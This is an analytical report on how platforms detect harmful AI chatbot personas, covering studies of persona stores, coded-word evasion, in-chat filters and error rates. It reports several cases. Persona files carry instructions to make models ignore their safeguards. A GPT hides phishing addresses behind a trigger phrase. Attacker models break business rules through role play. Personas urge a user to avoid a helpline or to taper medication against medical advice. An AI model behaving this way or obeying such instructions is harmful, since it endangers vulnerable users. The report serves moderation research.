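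In *Watch Your Language* (2023), two raters examined 244 comments from the news forum r/worldnews on which GPT-3.5 and the human moderators had disagreed. The raters sided with the model on 48% of the comments that only the model had flagged, and on 16% of those that only the moderators had removed. Overall, about a quarter of the model's apparent errors were not clearly errors. Most of the real errors occurred because the model lacked context, such as the earlier conversation or shared knowledge about the world.

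GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. But even a perfect reader would need the context of a conversation, and when an author publishes a persona, no conversation has happened yet.

### What the platforms say they check

Character.AI described its checks in October 2024, shortly after the public learned that the mother of a 14-year-old user who had killed himself was suing the company. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* quotes the announcement. The company said it looked for characters that broke its rules, using "industry-standard and custom blocklists that are regularly updated", and removed characters both proactively and in response to user reports. It also said it had just removed a group of characters and would add them to the custom lists.

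The company did not explain what an entry on these lists contains. If it is the character's name, the list will block a copy with the same name but not the same description under a new name. Blocking names makes sense when the complaint is about copyright. Character.AI gave much the same statement to Futurism, which had asked why characters from Harry Potter, *Game of Thrones* and *Looney Tunes* had vanished from the site, some with millions of chats.

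A name or keyword filter works less well against a theme. A few weeks after the October announcement, Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that the company seemed to have cracked down on the word "suicide" in character profiles. But users could still start new chats with some suicide-themed characters, and others that claimed expertise in "crisis intervention" went straight into scenes about suicidal thoughts.

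Harrison Dupré also found a character whose public description presented him as a sexual predator who forces himself on the user. The character had more than 80,000 conversations. Any reader would have recognised the violation. Better detection would not have helped, because Futurism had already reported the character to the company, which had left it online.

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives more detail for July to September 2025. Character.AI had 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. Nomi, a companion app whose users cannot share their characters, blocked certain keywords and descriptions at creation to prevent characters who present as children. Chai, another companion app, removed characters from its public feed and default search when a classifier flagged them as inappropriate for children.

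eSafety also asked each company for the error rates of its tools. Chub AI had none, and Nomi no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measures precision and recall, but the published findings don't include the figures. eSafety did not test any of the companies' answers.

According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company checks GPTs with automated tools such as its moderation API, a classifier that sorts text into categories of harm. If OpenAI finds a problem, it may block the GPT's distribution, and the author can edit the GPT or appeal. Automated systems and a trained team review user reports. OpenAI does not specify in that document whether the classifier reads the author's full instructions or only the public listing. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI mentions testing a persona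 in conversation in these statements.

JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* lets moderators remove a character because its description is deliberately ambiguous, contradicts itself or seems built to get around the rules. Moderators then don't have to work out what an ambiguous persona would do, but some authors who were merely careless presumably lose their characters too.

### A study of 786,036 personas

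*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to measure harmful personas by reading them. Over five months, the team collected 786,036 personas from six stores. They obtained the instructions for only 57,317, or 7%, because most persona creators do not publish them. For the GPT Store, they had to extract the instructions by reverse engineering.

| Store | Personas collected | Instructions obtained | Share of these flagged by both methods |
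|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.3% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | – |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

The figure for Character.AI is probably far too high for the site as a whole, because the team found those characters by searching for 232 keywords based on its own list of toxic words.

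That list had 31,783 entries in eight languages and 14 categories, from self-harm and extremism to gambling and politics. The researchers took words from the stores' policies and from public lists, then had GPT-4o add more and translate them. They flagged a persona if its instructions contained at least two listed words. Separately, they had Llama 3 8B, a small model, score the instructions from 0 to 1 in each category, and they flagged any persona with a total of 0.6 or more. This is a low threshold, since a persona that scored 0.05 in every category would total 0.7.

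The word list flagged 23,985 personas and the model flagged 23,505. Both flagged 15,996, only about half of the 31,494 that at least one flagged, so Hou and colleagues' description of the results as largely consistent is true mainly of the totals. If each method had flagged the same number at random, they would have had about 9,800 in common, so there is some real agreement, with a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even this may overstate the agreement, because the researchers used the model's findings to add words to the list.

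The researchers found that 15,996 personas, or 27.9% of those with known instructions, contained text that both of their automated methods flagged as suspicious. They write in the abstract that these personas "generated harmful content", but they didn't use either method to check anything a persona had generated. The paper gives no precision or recall for either method, so we don't know how many of these personas would have harmed anyone.

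The words that triggered the list give some reason to doubt it. They include "violent" (found in 7,581 personas), "explicit" (6,695), "fight" (5,039), "love" (3,680) and "power" (2,668). The team tried to remove neutral words by looking for common ones that usually appeared without any other listed word, but these stayed on the list. A description of a knight who would fight for love therefore contains two listed words. The safety instruction "never be violent or explicit" also contains two, so it can trigger the filter as well.

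FlowGPT accounts for 13,562 of the 15,996 flagged personas, or 85%. It allows adult content if authors label it, and going by the paper's percentages, about 8,900 of the flagged personas carried that label. So more than half of the personas the paper describes as having "malicious intent" were labelled as adult content on a site that permits it. The 27.9% figure mostly reflects FlowGPT and how many of its users write sexual or violent fiction.

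#### Descriptions that do not match the instructions

Hou and colleagues also had Llama compare the public descriptions of 42,892 personas with their instructions, and 35.31% scored below 0.6 for consistency. A few were plainly deceptive. One FlowGPT persona was advertised as "the most secure AI source", but its instructions contained complete code for spreading malware. More often, the details differed or the description left something out, which is normal for a short advertisement. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, found that many GPTs had only brief, general descriptions that did not make clear what the GPT could do.

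Hou and colleagues report that 57.38% of the mismatched personas contained "harmful content", but they do not specify whether both methods had to flag a persona or just one. If both did, the rate is about twice the overall rate of 27.9%, and a mismatch is a useful warning. If one was enough, the overall rate is 55%, and a mismatch is almost useless to a moderator as a warning.

Even the full instructions can leave out part of a persona. As an experiment, the team published a GPT that would have looked like a task manager to a reviewer who read only its listing. It had an attached file full of phishing addresses, which a user could retrieve by typing a particular phrase. The team deleted the GPT after the test.

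#### From reading to testing

In the last step, the researchers searched the 31,494 personas that at least one method had flagged, looking for keywords related to malware, phishing, data theft, denial-of-service attacks and disinformation. They then sent the matching personas ordinary requests for such material, and repeated a refused request up to three times. Of these personas, 616 could produce at least one kind, most often malware (198).

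That is 2% of the personas flagged by reading, but the other 98% were not necessarily false alarms. The team tested only the keyword matches, and only for these five harms, so a persona that encouraged self-harm could not have been among the 616. It did not test any personas that both methods had passed, so recall is unknown. It also did not send the same requests to the base models, so some of the 616 may have done only what their base models would also do, like most of the failing GPTs in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues.

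As far as outsiders could tell, the stores removed very few personas for breaking the rules. During the five months, 5,462 personas disappeared, and Hou and colleagues thought that policy violations probably explained 132 of these removals, or about one in 6,000 of the personas collected. One of the 132 was a GPT that gave medical advice. The stores may have blocked other personas before they were listed, which a researcher collecting public listings would not see.

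### Why most flagged personas could be harmless

Suppose a platform hosts a million personas and 1% of them are harmful. Its reader is better than any described so far: it catches 80% of the harmful personas and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful personas | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 990,000 harmless personas | 49,500 | 940,500 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged personas are harmful, which is a precision of 14%. In general, if b is the share of personas that are harmful, r the recall and f the false alarm rate,

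precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) )

The harmless group is 99 times as large as the harmful one, so even a small error rate in it can produce more false alarms than correct detections. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the platform would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.8%. With the error rates that Kolla and colleagues measured on Reddit posts, precision would be about 5%.

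A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If the platform ran another reader with the same error rates and acted only when both flagged a persona, it would act on 6,400 harmful personas and 2,475 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 72%, while recall would fall to 64%. This assumes that the errors are independent. Two programs reading the same text are likely to misjudge the same sentences, so an actual pair would do worse.

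Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the platform does with the flags. If it deletes every flagged persona, about six innocent authors lose their work for each harmful persona removed. If moderators spend half a minute on each one instead, the job takes about 480 hours, or 30 hours for each of Character.AI's 16 moderators, which is quite manageable as a one-off. But the moderators read the same text as the software, and sometimes that text doesn't show whether the persona is harmful.

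### What the text can and cannot settle

Moderators can settle a case by reading the persona when its text already breaks the rules, such as by including malware code in the instructions or stating a purpose that the platform forbids. The choice of model doesn't affect these cases, and a good moderator of posts could handle them without new training.

Suppose a user writes a persona called Silas, a retired safe-breaker who boasts about his old jobs. The prompt contains no criminal instructions, and characters like him are common in crime novels. On one model, Silas tells a long story about the night in 1974 when his torch ran out of gas. On another, a user asks how he would open a particular make of safe, and he gives a method that works. Both replies suit the character and come from the same prompt, so a moderator can't tell from reading it which kind of reply a user will get. Liao and colleagues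 found an elevenfold difference in unsafe conversations between models that played identical characters.

A platform knows which model it uses, and could learn from past tests that safe-breaker personas tend to produce harmful replies on it. The classifier that Wei and colleagues trained shows that a character's traits help predict risk, but it only predicts how characters of a certain kind will behave. That is a good reason to test Silas before testing a gentle gardener, but a poor reason to delete him, since many villains never give anyone usable advice and a platform that removed them all would lose much of its fiction.

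Reading can also fail when a persona has too little text to judge. Many Character.AI personas seem to consist of little more than a name and a greeting. Other personas look innocent, such as the document-search GPT that wrote a student's essay. Nothing in its listing would have put it on any blocklist.

### Reading compared with testing

A word list costs almost nothing to run. A language model can read a persona in one call. A behavioural test with five questions takes about eleven calls, if one writes the questions, five produce the answers and five judge them. This is still cheap. At the rate Rodriguez and colleagues paid, judging the answers for a million personas would cost about $7,800, not including the cost of writing the questions and generating the answers.

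Finding rare failures takes many tests. A persona that fails on 2% of questions will still answer 50 questions without a failure 36% of the time, and asking a million personas 50 questions each would mean generating 50 million replies. The platform also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, whereas it needs to reread a persona only when the author edits it or the rules change.

Reading a persona can reveal some problems that testing misses. The task-manager GPT displayed its phishing addresses only when a user typed the right phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase could have asked many questions without finding the addresses, but a reviewer who opened the attached file would have seen them at once.

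A sensible platform would therefore read every persona but test only some. Of the 57,500 flagged personas in the example above, it could remove those whose text clearly breaks a rule and test the rest. At 50 questions each, that is at most 2.9 million replies instead of 50 million. The platform should also test its most popular personas, flagged or not, because some personas are used far more than others. In Hou and colleagues' data, one Character.AI persona had almost 32 million interactions, while a typical one had a few hundred.

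Finally, it should test a random sample of the personas that the reader passed, because it has no other way to learn what reading misses. The sample must be large. The 942,500 unflagged personas in the example include 2,000 harmful ones, or about one in 470, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain only about 11 harmful ones.

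## How do people hide harmful personas, compared with harmful posts?

People hide harmful personas mostly in ways they already used for posts, such as altered spellings, coded words, pictures and links to other sites. Unlike a post, a persona needs a disguise that both the model and the audience can decode, and it may contain nothing harmful until a user adds it in the chat. Many people who write harmful personas don't hide them, though. Almost all the harmful characters in Graphika's large 2025 count were openly labelled.

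### Altered words and missing hashtags

In 2012 Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and showed a warning before the results of others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in *Thyghgapp* (2016), which is named after one of the misspelled hashtags that followed. Users had respelled the moderated hashtags, and the new spellings became more complex over time. Communities that used the new spellings had 15–30% higher participation and support, and their posts had more tags about self-harm.

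The restrictions clearly failed to break up the community, but it is harder to tell whether they made it stronger. People who learn a new spelling to keep posting are probably the most committed members, and they might have been more active even without the restrictions.

Some users gave up hashtags. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) found 96 Instagram accounts by searching names and biographies for eating-disorder terms, a kind of search that Instagram did not block. Tumblr's recommendations led to another 50 accounts. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts that Gerrard examined (30%) had a hashtag. Users recognised each other by other signs, such as target weights in a biography, fasting challenges or a style of photograph. Some added that they were not promoting anything, apparently to reassure moderators. Gerrard needed a long time to learn these signs, whereas a paid moderator has a few seconds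 per post.

Gerrard did not compare these accounts with ordinary ones, so some users may have left out hashtags for reasons unrelated to moderation. The accounts were also not very well hidden, since a search for plain words in their biographies found them. Instagram was checking hashtags but not biographies.

On TikTok, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) found coded eating-disorder hashtags alongside mainstream ones, so people may come across the harmful videos by accident. A student who collected 2,647 TikTok videos in 2024 and 2025 also found people using coded hashtags after bans, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Psychological Sciences undergraduate researcher examines how TikTok may amplify eating disorder*. These studies support the finding that users work around banned words, but nobody seems to have repeated the engagement comparison on TikTok.

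Many people disguise words even when their posts break no rule. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 Chinese-language videos that retell the plots of films. About 80% of the channels altered words in their captions, and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word, most often about killing or death. The narrators usually said the original words aloud. Most of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Douyin's vice-president has said that its word restrictions apply only to online selling and that the circulating lists of forbidden words are rumours. Zhao concludes that creators respond more to what they believe about moderation than to what platforms remove.

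Film summaries contain a lot of violence, so other kinds of video may have fewer altered words. Still, a moderator who treated every odd spelling as a sign of bad intent would mostly flag people who were only summarizing thrillers.

### How much disguise is too much?

A disguise has to fool the filter while its audience can still find and understand the message. Gerrard describes users who want to be partly visible, so that people like them can find them but moderators cannot. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a formula. Let d be the amount of disguise, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the chance that a filter flags it. The writer wants to make this as large as possible:

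U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised message, but the filter flags it 80% of the time. The message then gets past the filter and is understood in 18% of cases. With more disguise, 60% of readers understand it and the filter flags it half the time, which gives 30%. With even more, 10% understand it and the filter flags it 10% of the time, which gives 9%. The writer does best with the middle level of disguise. Members of a close community know more of each other's references, so they can use heavier disguises than strangers can.

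To measure the trade-off, Fillies and colleagues took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each in seven ways at five strengths, making 700 sentences. They tested whether seven language models could flag the sentences as misinformation and, separately, whether the models could restore the original words.

Simple character swaps had little effect on detection. Even at the heaviest level, GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements. Code words, which replace a term with an unrelated one, hid the statements better. The researchers estimate that it took roughly two to four code words to get half of the statements past each model, but only about one to stop the same model from restoring most of the replaced words. The models could often recognize a statement from the rest of the sentence even when they could not decode the replaced word.

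No people took part in the experiment, which is a serious limitation because code words are meant for people who already know them. A community member might easily understand a sentence that all seven models failed to decode. The results do suggest why communities have to teach their codes to newcomers, which slows them down.

### Personas with plain labels

*Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by the online network analysis company Graphika, applies the same kind of investigation to personas. Graphika's analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for personas active on 31 January 2025, using search terms for three kinds of harm: sexualised minors, encouragement of eating disorders or self-harm, and violent extremism.

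To learn how persona writers worked, the researchers also collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums and grouped them by meaning. They read archived 4chan threads and public Discord servers, and followed links from a network of X users interested in eating disorders and self-harm.

The analysts found more than 10,000 personas labelled as sexualised minors or as role play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, a site for sharing persona files, where 7,140 had one kind of label and about 4,000 had another. The other four services had just over 100 between them. In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the report, said that moderation varied widely between platforms and that he thought the companies' failures were more likely due to a lack of resources and experience than to bad motives.

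The people who wrote harmful personas on Chub AI hardly hid the forbidden theme, and put it in the label so that other users could find it. Openly harmful posts can also stay online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) traced far-right videos that used popular TikTok sounds and found that very few disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit. This may be because TikTok relies heavily on its users to report such videos.

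A search for labels misses any persona whose author avoided the expected words. Authors have more reason to avoid those words on a strict service, so the low count on the other four services could mean they host fewer such personas, their authors hide them better, or both. Some services block certain search terms, and Graphika found that users get around this by searching external catalogues of the same personas.

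The analysts did not talk to any of the personas that sexualised minors, so the count measures what authors offered, not how often the models behind the personas would have complied. The label is enough to show that a persona breaks a rule against creating such characters. The count is also a poor measure of use. Graphika's illustrated examples on Chub AI had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each, while one on JanitorAI had 4.5 million. Removing that one persona could affect more conversations than removing dozens of those on Chub AI.

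Violent extremist personas were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any service, out of what Graphika describes as tens or hundreds of thousands of personas. Graphika's range probably understates the total, since Lee and Joseph collected about three million character pages from Character.AI alone. Many of the extremist personas represented real killers, and most of the mass shooters among them seemed to exist for erotic role play, with the murders as a backstory.

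Graphika links interest in such characters to an established online fandom for true crime, but personas that repeated extremist ideology or hate speech with no erotic purpose seemed to come from individuals acting alone. People acting alone have no coded language shared with a community, so searching for plain names may catch a larger share of these personas than of eating-disorder ones. Some people who made other personas disguised the name of a man accused of killing a health-insurance executive by misspelling it, and relied on the picture to identify him.

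The analysts talked to eating-disorder personas. Some encouraged fasting in a friendly way, and others insulted the user for eating. Many people who shared these personas belonged to networks that long predated chatbots. The analysts also easily got similar coaching from general-purpose chatbots, so deleting the personas would not have removed every source of it.

### One altered name

In late 2024, Futurism found a Character.AI persona called "4n4 Coach". "4n4" is a respelling of "ana", a long-standing abbreviation for anorexia. The public description presented a weight-loss coach who helps people feel great, in words that would be ordinary in a gym advertisement.

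A reporter posing as a 16-year-old gave a Character.AI persona a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range, and a target weight that would have been dangerously low. The persona approved the target and recommended far less food than US guidelines advise for a girl that age, along with at least an hour of hard exercise every day. Users had already had more than 13,900 chats with it, and Character.AI removed it only after Futurism pointed it out.

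Another persona was called simply "Ana", and its public profile described it as anorexic. The reporters found both this persona and the one with the respelling through simple keyword searches, and both stayed online until the reporters flagged them. The respelling may have fooled a filter, but the persona that used it might have stayed up without it.

A word blocklist that converts digits to letters would match "4n4" to "ana". Ana is also a common woman's name, so blocking it would remove many harmless characters. The word "anorexic" in a profile is better evidence, though it also appears in stories about recovery. A model that processed the name and description together might have detected that the coach's name contradicted the cheerful text.

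### Where the harmful part can be

A post's message is usually in the text, picture or sound that readers receive. A persona's author can put a message in more places, and the author, the chatting user and the platform do not all see the same ones.

| Hiding place | Can chatting users see it? | Can the platform see it before a chat? | Closest counterpart on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded name or description | Yes | Yes | Coded hashtag or dog whistle |
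| Picture | Yes | Yes | Coded image or sound |
| Hidden instructions or file | Usually not | Yes | Private group |
| Page behind a link | Yes, if they follow it | Yes, if it follows the link | Link in a comment or profile |
| Chatting user's messages | Only that user | No | Private message |

#### Codes that the model understands

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but has a second meaning for some. Teenagers' videos contain similar coded language. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) identified 13 types in 1,755 potentially harmful videos on Douyin and Kwai. The codes had stable meanings that were familiar to the community.

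For a persona, the code needs one more reader. If the base model does not understand a coded instruction, the character will not behave as its author intended. Writing K(d) for the chance that the model understands, the author now wants to maximise

U(d) × K(d) × (1 − D(d))

If the platform checks only the public listing, the author can get around part of this problem by using coded language there and plain words in the hidden instructions.

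Models can interpret some of these codes. One eating-disorder persona that Graphika tested gave the community's definition of a coded term without further prompting. This gives persona authors only a limited advantage, because the platform can use the same model to review personas. If the model can interpret a coded name when it plays the character, it has a fair chance of doing so when it checks the listing.

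A model that can decipher altered spelling may still fail to use that ability when judging a text. With one kind of altered spelling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could restore most of the original words even at the heaviest level that Fillies and colleagues tested, yet it missed half of the false statements once about three words had changed. A platform might therefore get better results by having a model rewrite each persona in plain language before judging it, though this would require a second model call per persona.

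Newcomers benefit most from the model's knowledge. Gerrard had to study thousands of posts to learn the community's signs, but a persona can explain a code to anyone who asks, then continue in ordinary words. Personas may therefore reach people who were once kept out because they didn't know the code. The personas' replies are also easier to check than the original posts because their meaning is in plain text.

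#### Hidden instructions and links

Private groups and accounts already hide material from outsiders. Of the 96 Instagram accounts that Gerrard found, 22 were private. But the platform can read private posts, just as it can read a persona's hidden instructions, so neither is hidden from a company that looks at everything on its servers.

Harmful posts in a private group reach its members, while hidden instructions can shape the replies of a persona that anyone can open. Because users cannot see the instructions, they can report only the replies, after someone has already read them. For example, Hou and colleagues built a task-manager GPT that kept its phishing addresses in an attached file, where users could not see them.

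Hidden text can also change how the model behaves. Graphika found persona files and shared settings with built-in instructions intended to make a model ignore its safeguards. Posts have no good equivalent, since a post's text cannot change how the website works for the next reader. A platform that reads the full prompt should find these instructions fairly easy to spot, because an ordinary gardener or detective persona does not need them. However, some people may include them only to get a cautious model to write a love scene between adults, so they do not prove a harmful purpose.

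Links are a more familiar problem, because people also post them in comments and profiles. Some personas on Chub AI linked to outside pages with more persona files, many of which people could download and run on their own computers. Moderators have to decide whether to follow a link, and the page can change after they check it.

#### Pictures that contradict the text

Pictures let people avoid text filters on social media too. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos whose images or altered song lyrics carry a message about eating disorders. Viewers often recognise the message easily, but automated systems struggle to detect it, partly because the references change quickly.

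Graphika found personas whose descriptions called them adults but whose pictures and replies presented them as children. A moderator who sees only the description or only the picture will miss the mismatch, so moderators have to compare the two, as they would compare a photograph with its caption.

A persona's picture normally appears in the listing but isn't sent to the model. An author who wants the replies to match a misleading picture still has to use text to tell the model how to behave. That text may be indirect, such as a reference to school, or placed in the hidden instructions. A picture is therefore a slightly worse hiding place in a persona than in a post, where it can contain the whole message.

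#### Harm that arrives with the user

The chatting user's messages are the only hiding place the platform cannot inspect in advance. A user can open a chat with a harmless character and steer it towards a harmful subject. The persona's text, picture and files would all pass a careful review, and its author might strongly object to this use.

People can also use the comments under a harmless post for harmful exchanges. But other readers can see and report the comments, and a moderator can delete them without touching the post. Messages to a persona stay in a private chat. If the platform deletes the persona, the user can send the same messages to another one.

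Users can also teach each other what to type. Graphika found communities that share chat transcripts, some of which show how to talk to a particular persona. For those users, part of what makes the persona harmful is in the transcript, so checking the persona won't reveal it.

The closest match on social media to a chat with a persona is perhaps a private message between two people, because both are written after any check on public material and have a small audience. A person who receives a private message can refuse to answer or report the sender. When the recipient is a persona, the model may refuse, but there is no other person to report the user.

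#### Harmless text with a harmful use

Harmful posts can be hard to recognise even when nobody has hidden anything. Gerrard notes that the same photograph of a slim, muscular body can encourage one person to exercise and another to starve. Lists of current and target weights also appear on ordinary fitness accounts, and the numbers may be the only sign that something is wrong.

A strict fitness coach persona creates the same problem, except that the user gives the numbers, such as their weight, during the chat. A prompt that tells the coach to be firm and reject excuses may suit a heavy smoker training for a first five-kilometre run, but the same prompt could be dangerous for an underweight teenager who wants to lose another ten kilograms.

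A persona with a supportive description can still give harmful replies. Futurism tested a "virtual boyfriend" whose profile offered comfort to people with eating disorders. When the reporter mentioned calling a helpline, the persona objected and said that only it could help. It later claimed that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders.

The profile resembles the notes in which some of the account owners Gerrard studied denied promoting anything. A moderator could compare those denials with the rest of the account, but a new persona has no earlier posts to check. Its author may have sincerely meant the boyfriend to be comforting, and the model may have added the jealousy because its training text contains many possessive boyfriends. A tester would have to pose as someone with an eating disorder and mention the helpline to find out how the boyfriend treats such a user.

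## What can be checked while the conversation is running?

A platform can check each message a user sends, each reply before the user sees it, and the conversation as a whole. If it finds a problem, it can refuse the request, take the AI out of character, direct the user to help, or end the chat. Only these checks can deal with harmful content that a user introduces when the persona itself is harmless. But these checks are sometimes wrong, and even a small error rate per reply can make at least one error likely over a long conversation.

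### The user's message

A platform can filter the user's message before the model responds. If someone asks for a sexual scene involving a child, the platform can detect the request and block it before it reaches the model. As with posts, the filter can be a word blocklist, a classifier or a language model given a written rule.

Checking the user's messages can't catch harm that starts with the persona. When Futurism's reporter mentioned a helpline to the "virtual boyfriend", only the persona's reply was harmful.

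### The reply

A filter on the reply checks the words the user is about to see, regardless of what led to them. The platform has to hold the reply until the check is complete, so a service that displays replies word by word must either stop doing so or accept that a user may read half of a harmful sentence before it disappears.

A blocked reply doesn't have to interrupt the chat, because the model can write another. Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, generates several possible replies to each message, so if one fails the filter, another can take its place. But the replies are likely to fail together, because the model writes them all from the same conversation. A filter that wrongly rejects one battle scene in a harmless war story will probably reject the next two as well. If the filter wrongly rejects 5% of the replies in that story, three candidates will probably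 all fail more often than once in 8,000 messages (0.05³), the rate if failures were independent.

Sometimes neither the message nor the reply looks harmful. *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), recounts the lawsuit over the 14-year-old Character.AI user who killed himself. His last message asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The persona replied, "Please do, my sweet king." A word filter would flag neither line. They are alarming only to someone who knows that he had already told the persona about suicidal thoughts, according to the lawsuit.

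### Live chat and private messages

Platforms face similar time pressure when moderating the live chat beside a video stream. Software can hold a message back before it appears, and a moderator can delete a bad one and silence its writer for ten minutes. Other viewers also read the chat, and some will report what the software misses.

Nobody else sees a user's chat with a persona. According to eSafety, Character.AI confirmed 5,333 reports about pornography, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of children from July to September 2025. That is very few for a service with millions of users, but it doesn't show how many harmful replies went unreported.

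Like chats with a persona, private messages between people have no audience, and on an end-to-end encrypted service the company can't read them. A persona platform always handles the text, because its model uses it to write the next reply. Unlike moderators of human messages, the platform can also discard a reply without silencing anyone, since no person wrote it.

### What four companion services checked

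The four services that answered eSafety's questions differed widely in how much they checked during those three months.

| Service | Checks on users' messages | Checks on replies | Dedicated trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | On all models | On all text, image and video models | 37 |
| Chai | On some models, with none on 22% | On the models it hosted itself | 6.5 |
| Nomi | For child sexual exploitation on 67% of models; for self-harm and pornography on 50% | For child sexual exploitation on 50% of models; figures for other harms conflict | 0 |
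| Chub AI | Word list for child sexual exploitation on 56% of models; nothing for self-harm or pornography | None | 0 |

Nomi had seven employees and said they shared the safety work. eSafety gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models whose replies were not checked for self-harm, with 17% in the text and 83% in the chart caption.

These percentages count models rather than conversations, so they could be misleading. Nomi's main model was among those with no check for pornography in replies. If that model handled most of the chats, most of Nomi's conversations had no such check.

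Some of this has changed. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Chai told eSafety about a system for redirecting certain harmful messages, and Character.AI told it about a system for detecting distress.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful and gets past every check. Call this rate q. If the risk is the same for every reply, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such reply in a conversation with n replies is

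P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Something with a 0.1% chance of happening in each reply has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of happening at least once in 300 replies. Wrong blocks add up in the same way, so a filter that wrongly blocks one reply in 200 will interrupt 78% of harmless 300-reply conversations at least once.

| Replies in the conversation | At least one undetected harmful reply (0.1% each) | At least one wrong block (0.5% each) |
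|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Most conversations are much shorter than 300 replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 145 chats donated by users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika. The median chat had 32 turns on Character.AI and 30 on Replika, which is about 16 replies if each side's messages count as separate turns. But a few very long chats raised Replika's mean to 564 turns, or roughly 280 replies.

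Long conversations also contain most of the messages in the largest set of logs from people who reported harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 such people, most of whose chats were with ChatGPT. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so the shorter half of the 4,761 conversations can contain no more than about 9% of the total. A platform that tests only the first few replies would check only a small part of these users' chats.

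The formula's assumptions fail in two ways. First, harmful replies cluster, partly because a reply that gets through stays in the conversation and gives the model a precedent. If 1% of conversations had a 10% risk per reply and the rest had none, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but only 1% of 300-reply conversations would contain a harmful reply, instead of 26%, and those would contain about 30 each. Second, wrong blocks cluster too. Someone writing a war novel may run into the filter every evening, while people who ask Bert about beans never do.

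The risk that a given reply is harmful can also rise during the conversation. If it climbed steadily from 0.1% to 1% over 300 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 81%. A platform that measured only the opening replies would estimate that chance at about 26%.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Models become much less reliable at following the rules in their instructions under pressure, but the length of a conversation seems to have far less effect by itself. The clearest comparison is in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models keep to a business's own rules. An online school, for instance, might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. The study tested six models on 1,100 such rules. In the three tests below, the model's instructions included the rules.

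| Test | Failure rate of the best model | Failure rate of the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden request | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Two to four permitted requests, then a forbidden one | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Conversation with an adaptive attacker | 25.1% | 84.4% |

A few ordinary exchanges before the forbidden request made no difference or slightly reduced the failure rate for five of the six models. The attacker was another model, which planned a strategy, began with harmless questions and adjusted to the replies for up to seven turns. Role play was among its most effective strategies.

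The attacker could try five strategies against each rule, and the model failed if any one of them worked. If the strategies succeeded independently, a single strategy would work about 6% of the time on the best model and 31% on the worst. That gap is much smaller than it appears in the table, but still large. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human annotators on the attack conversations (a kappa of 0.51). The models are now old, and the test used business assistants rather than characters.

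A standard content filter would have helped little, because it rated nearly all the forbidden requests as safe. The requests broke a rule specific to one business but contained no abuse or violence. A therapist persona that gives advice about medication raises the same difficulty, since the same advice may be appropriate from a doctor.

Hengesbach and Winters tested this on Character.AI. They chose four popular therapist personas and one psychiatrist persona, each with between 1.3 and 7.3 million interactions. One researcher played an adult who was unhappy with their antidepressant and their psychiatrist, and had one conversation of about 100 to 200 messages with each persona.

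At message 48, the user told one of the therapist personas that they might stop taking the medication. It asked about side effects and whether they had spoken to their doctor. About 15 messages later it was praising their bravery, and by message 97 it had provided a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that their psychiatrist favoured the drug, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist persona resisted for longer, but agreed at about message 150 and also provided a plan. The report describes no such plan from the other three.

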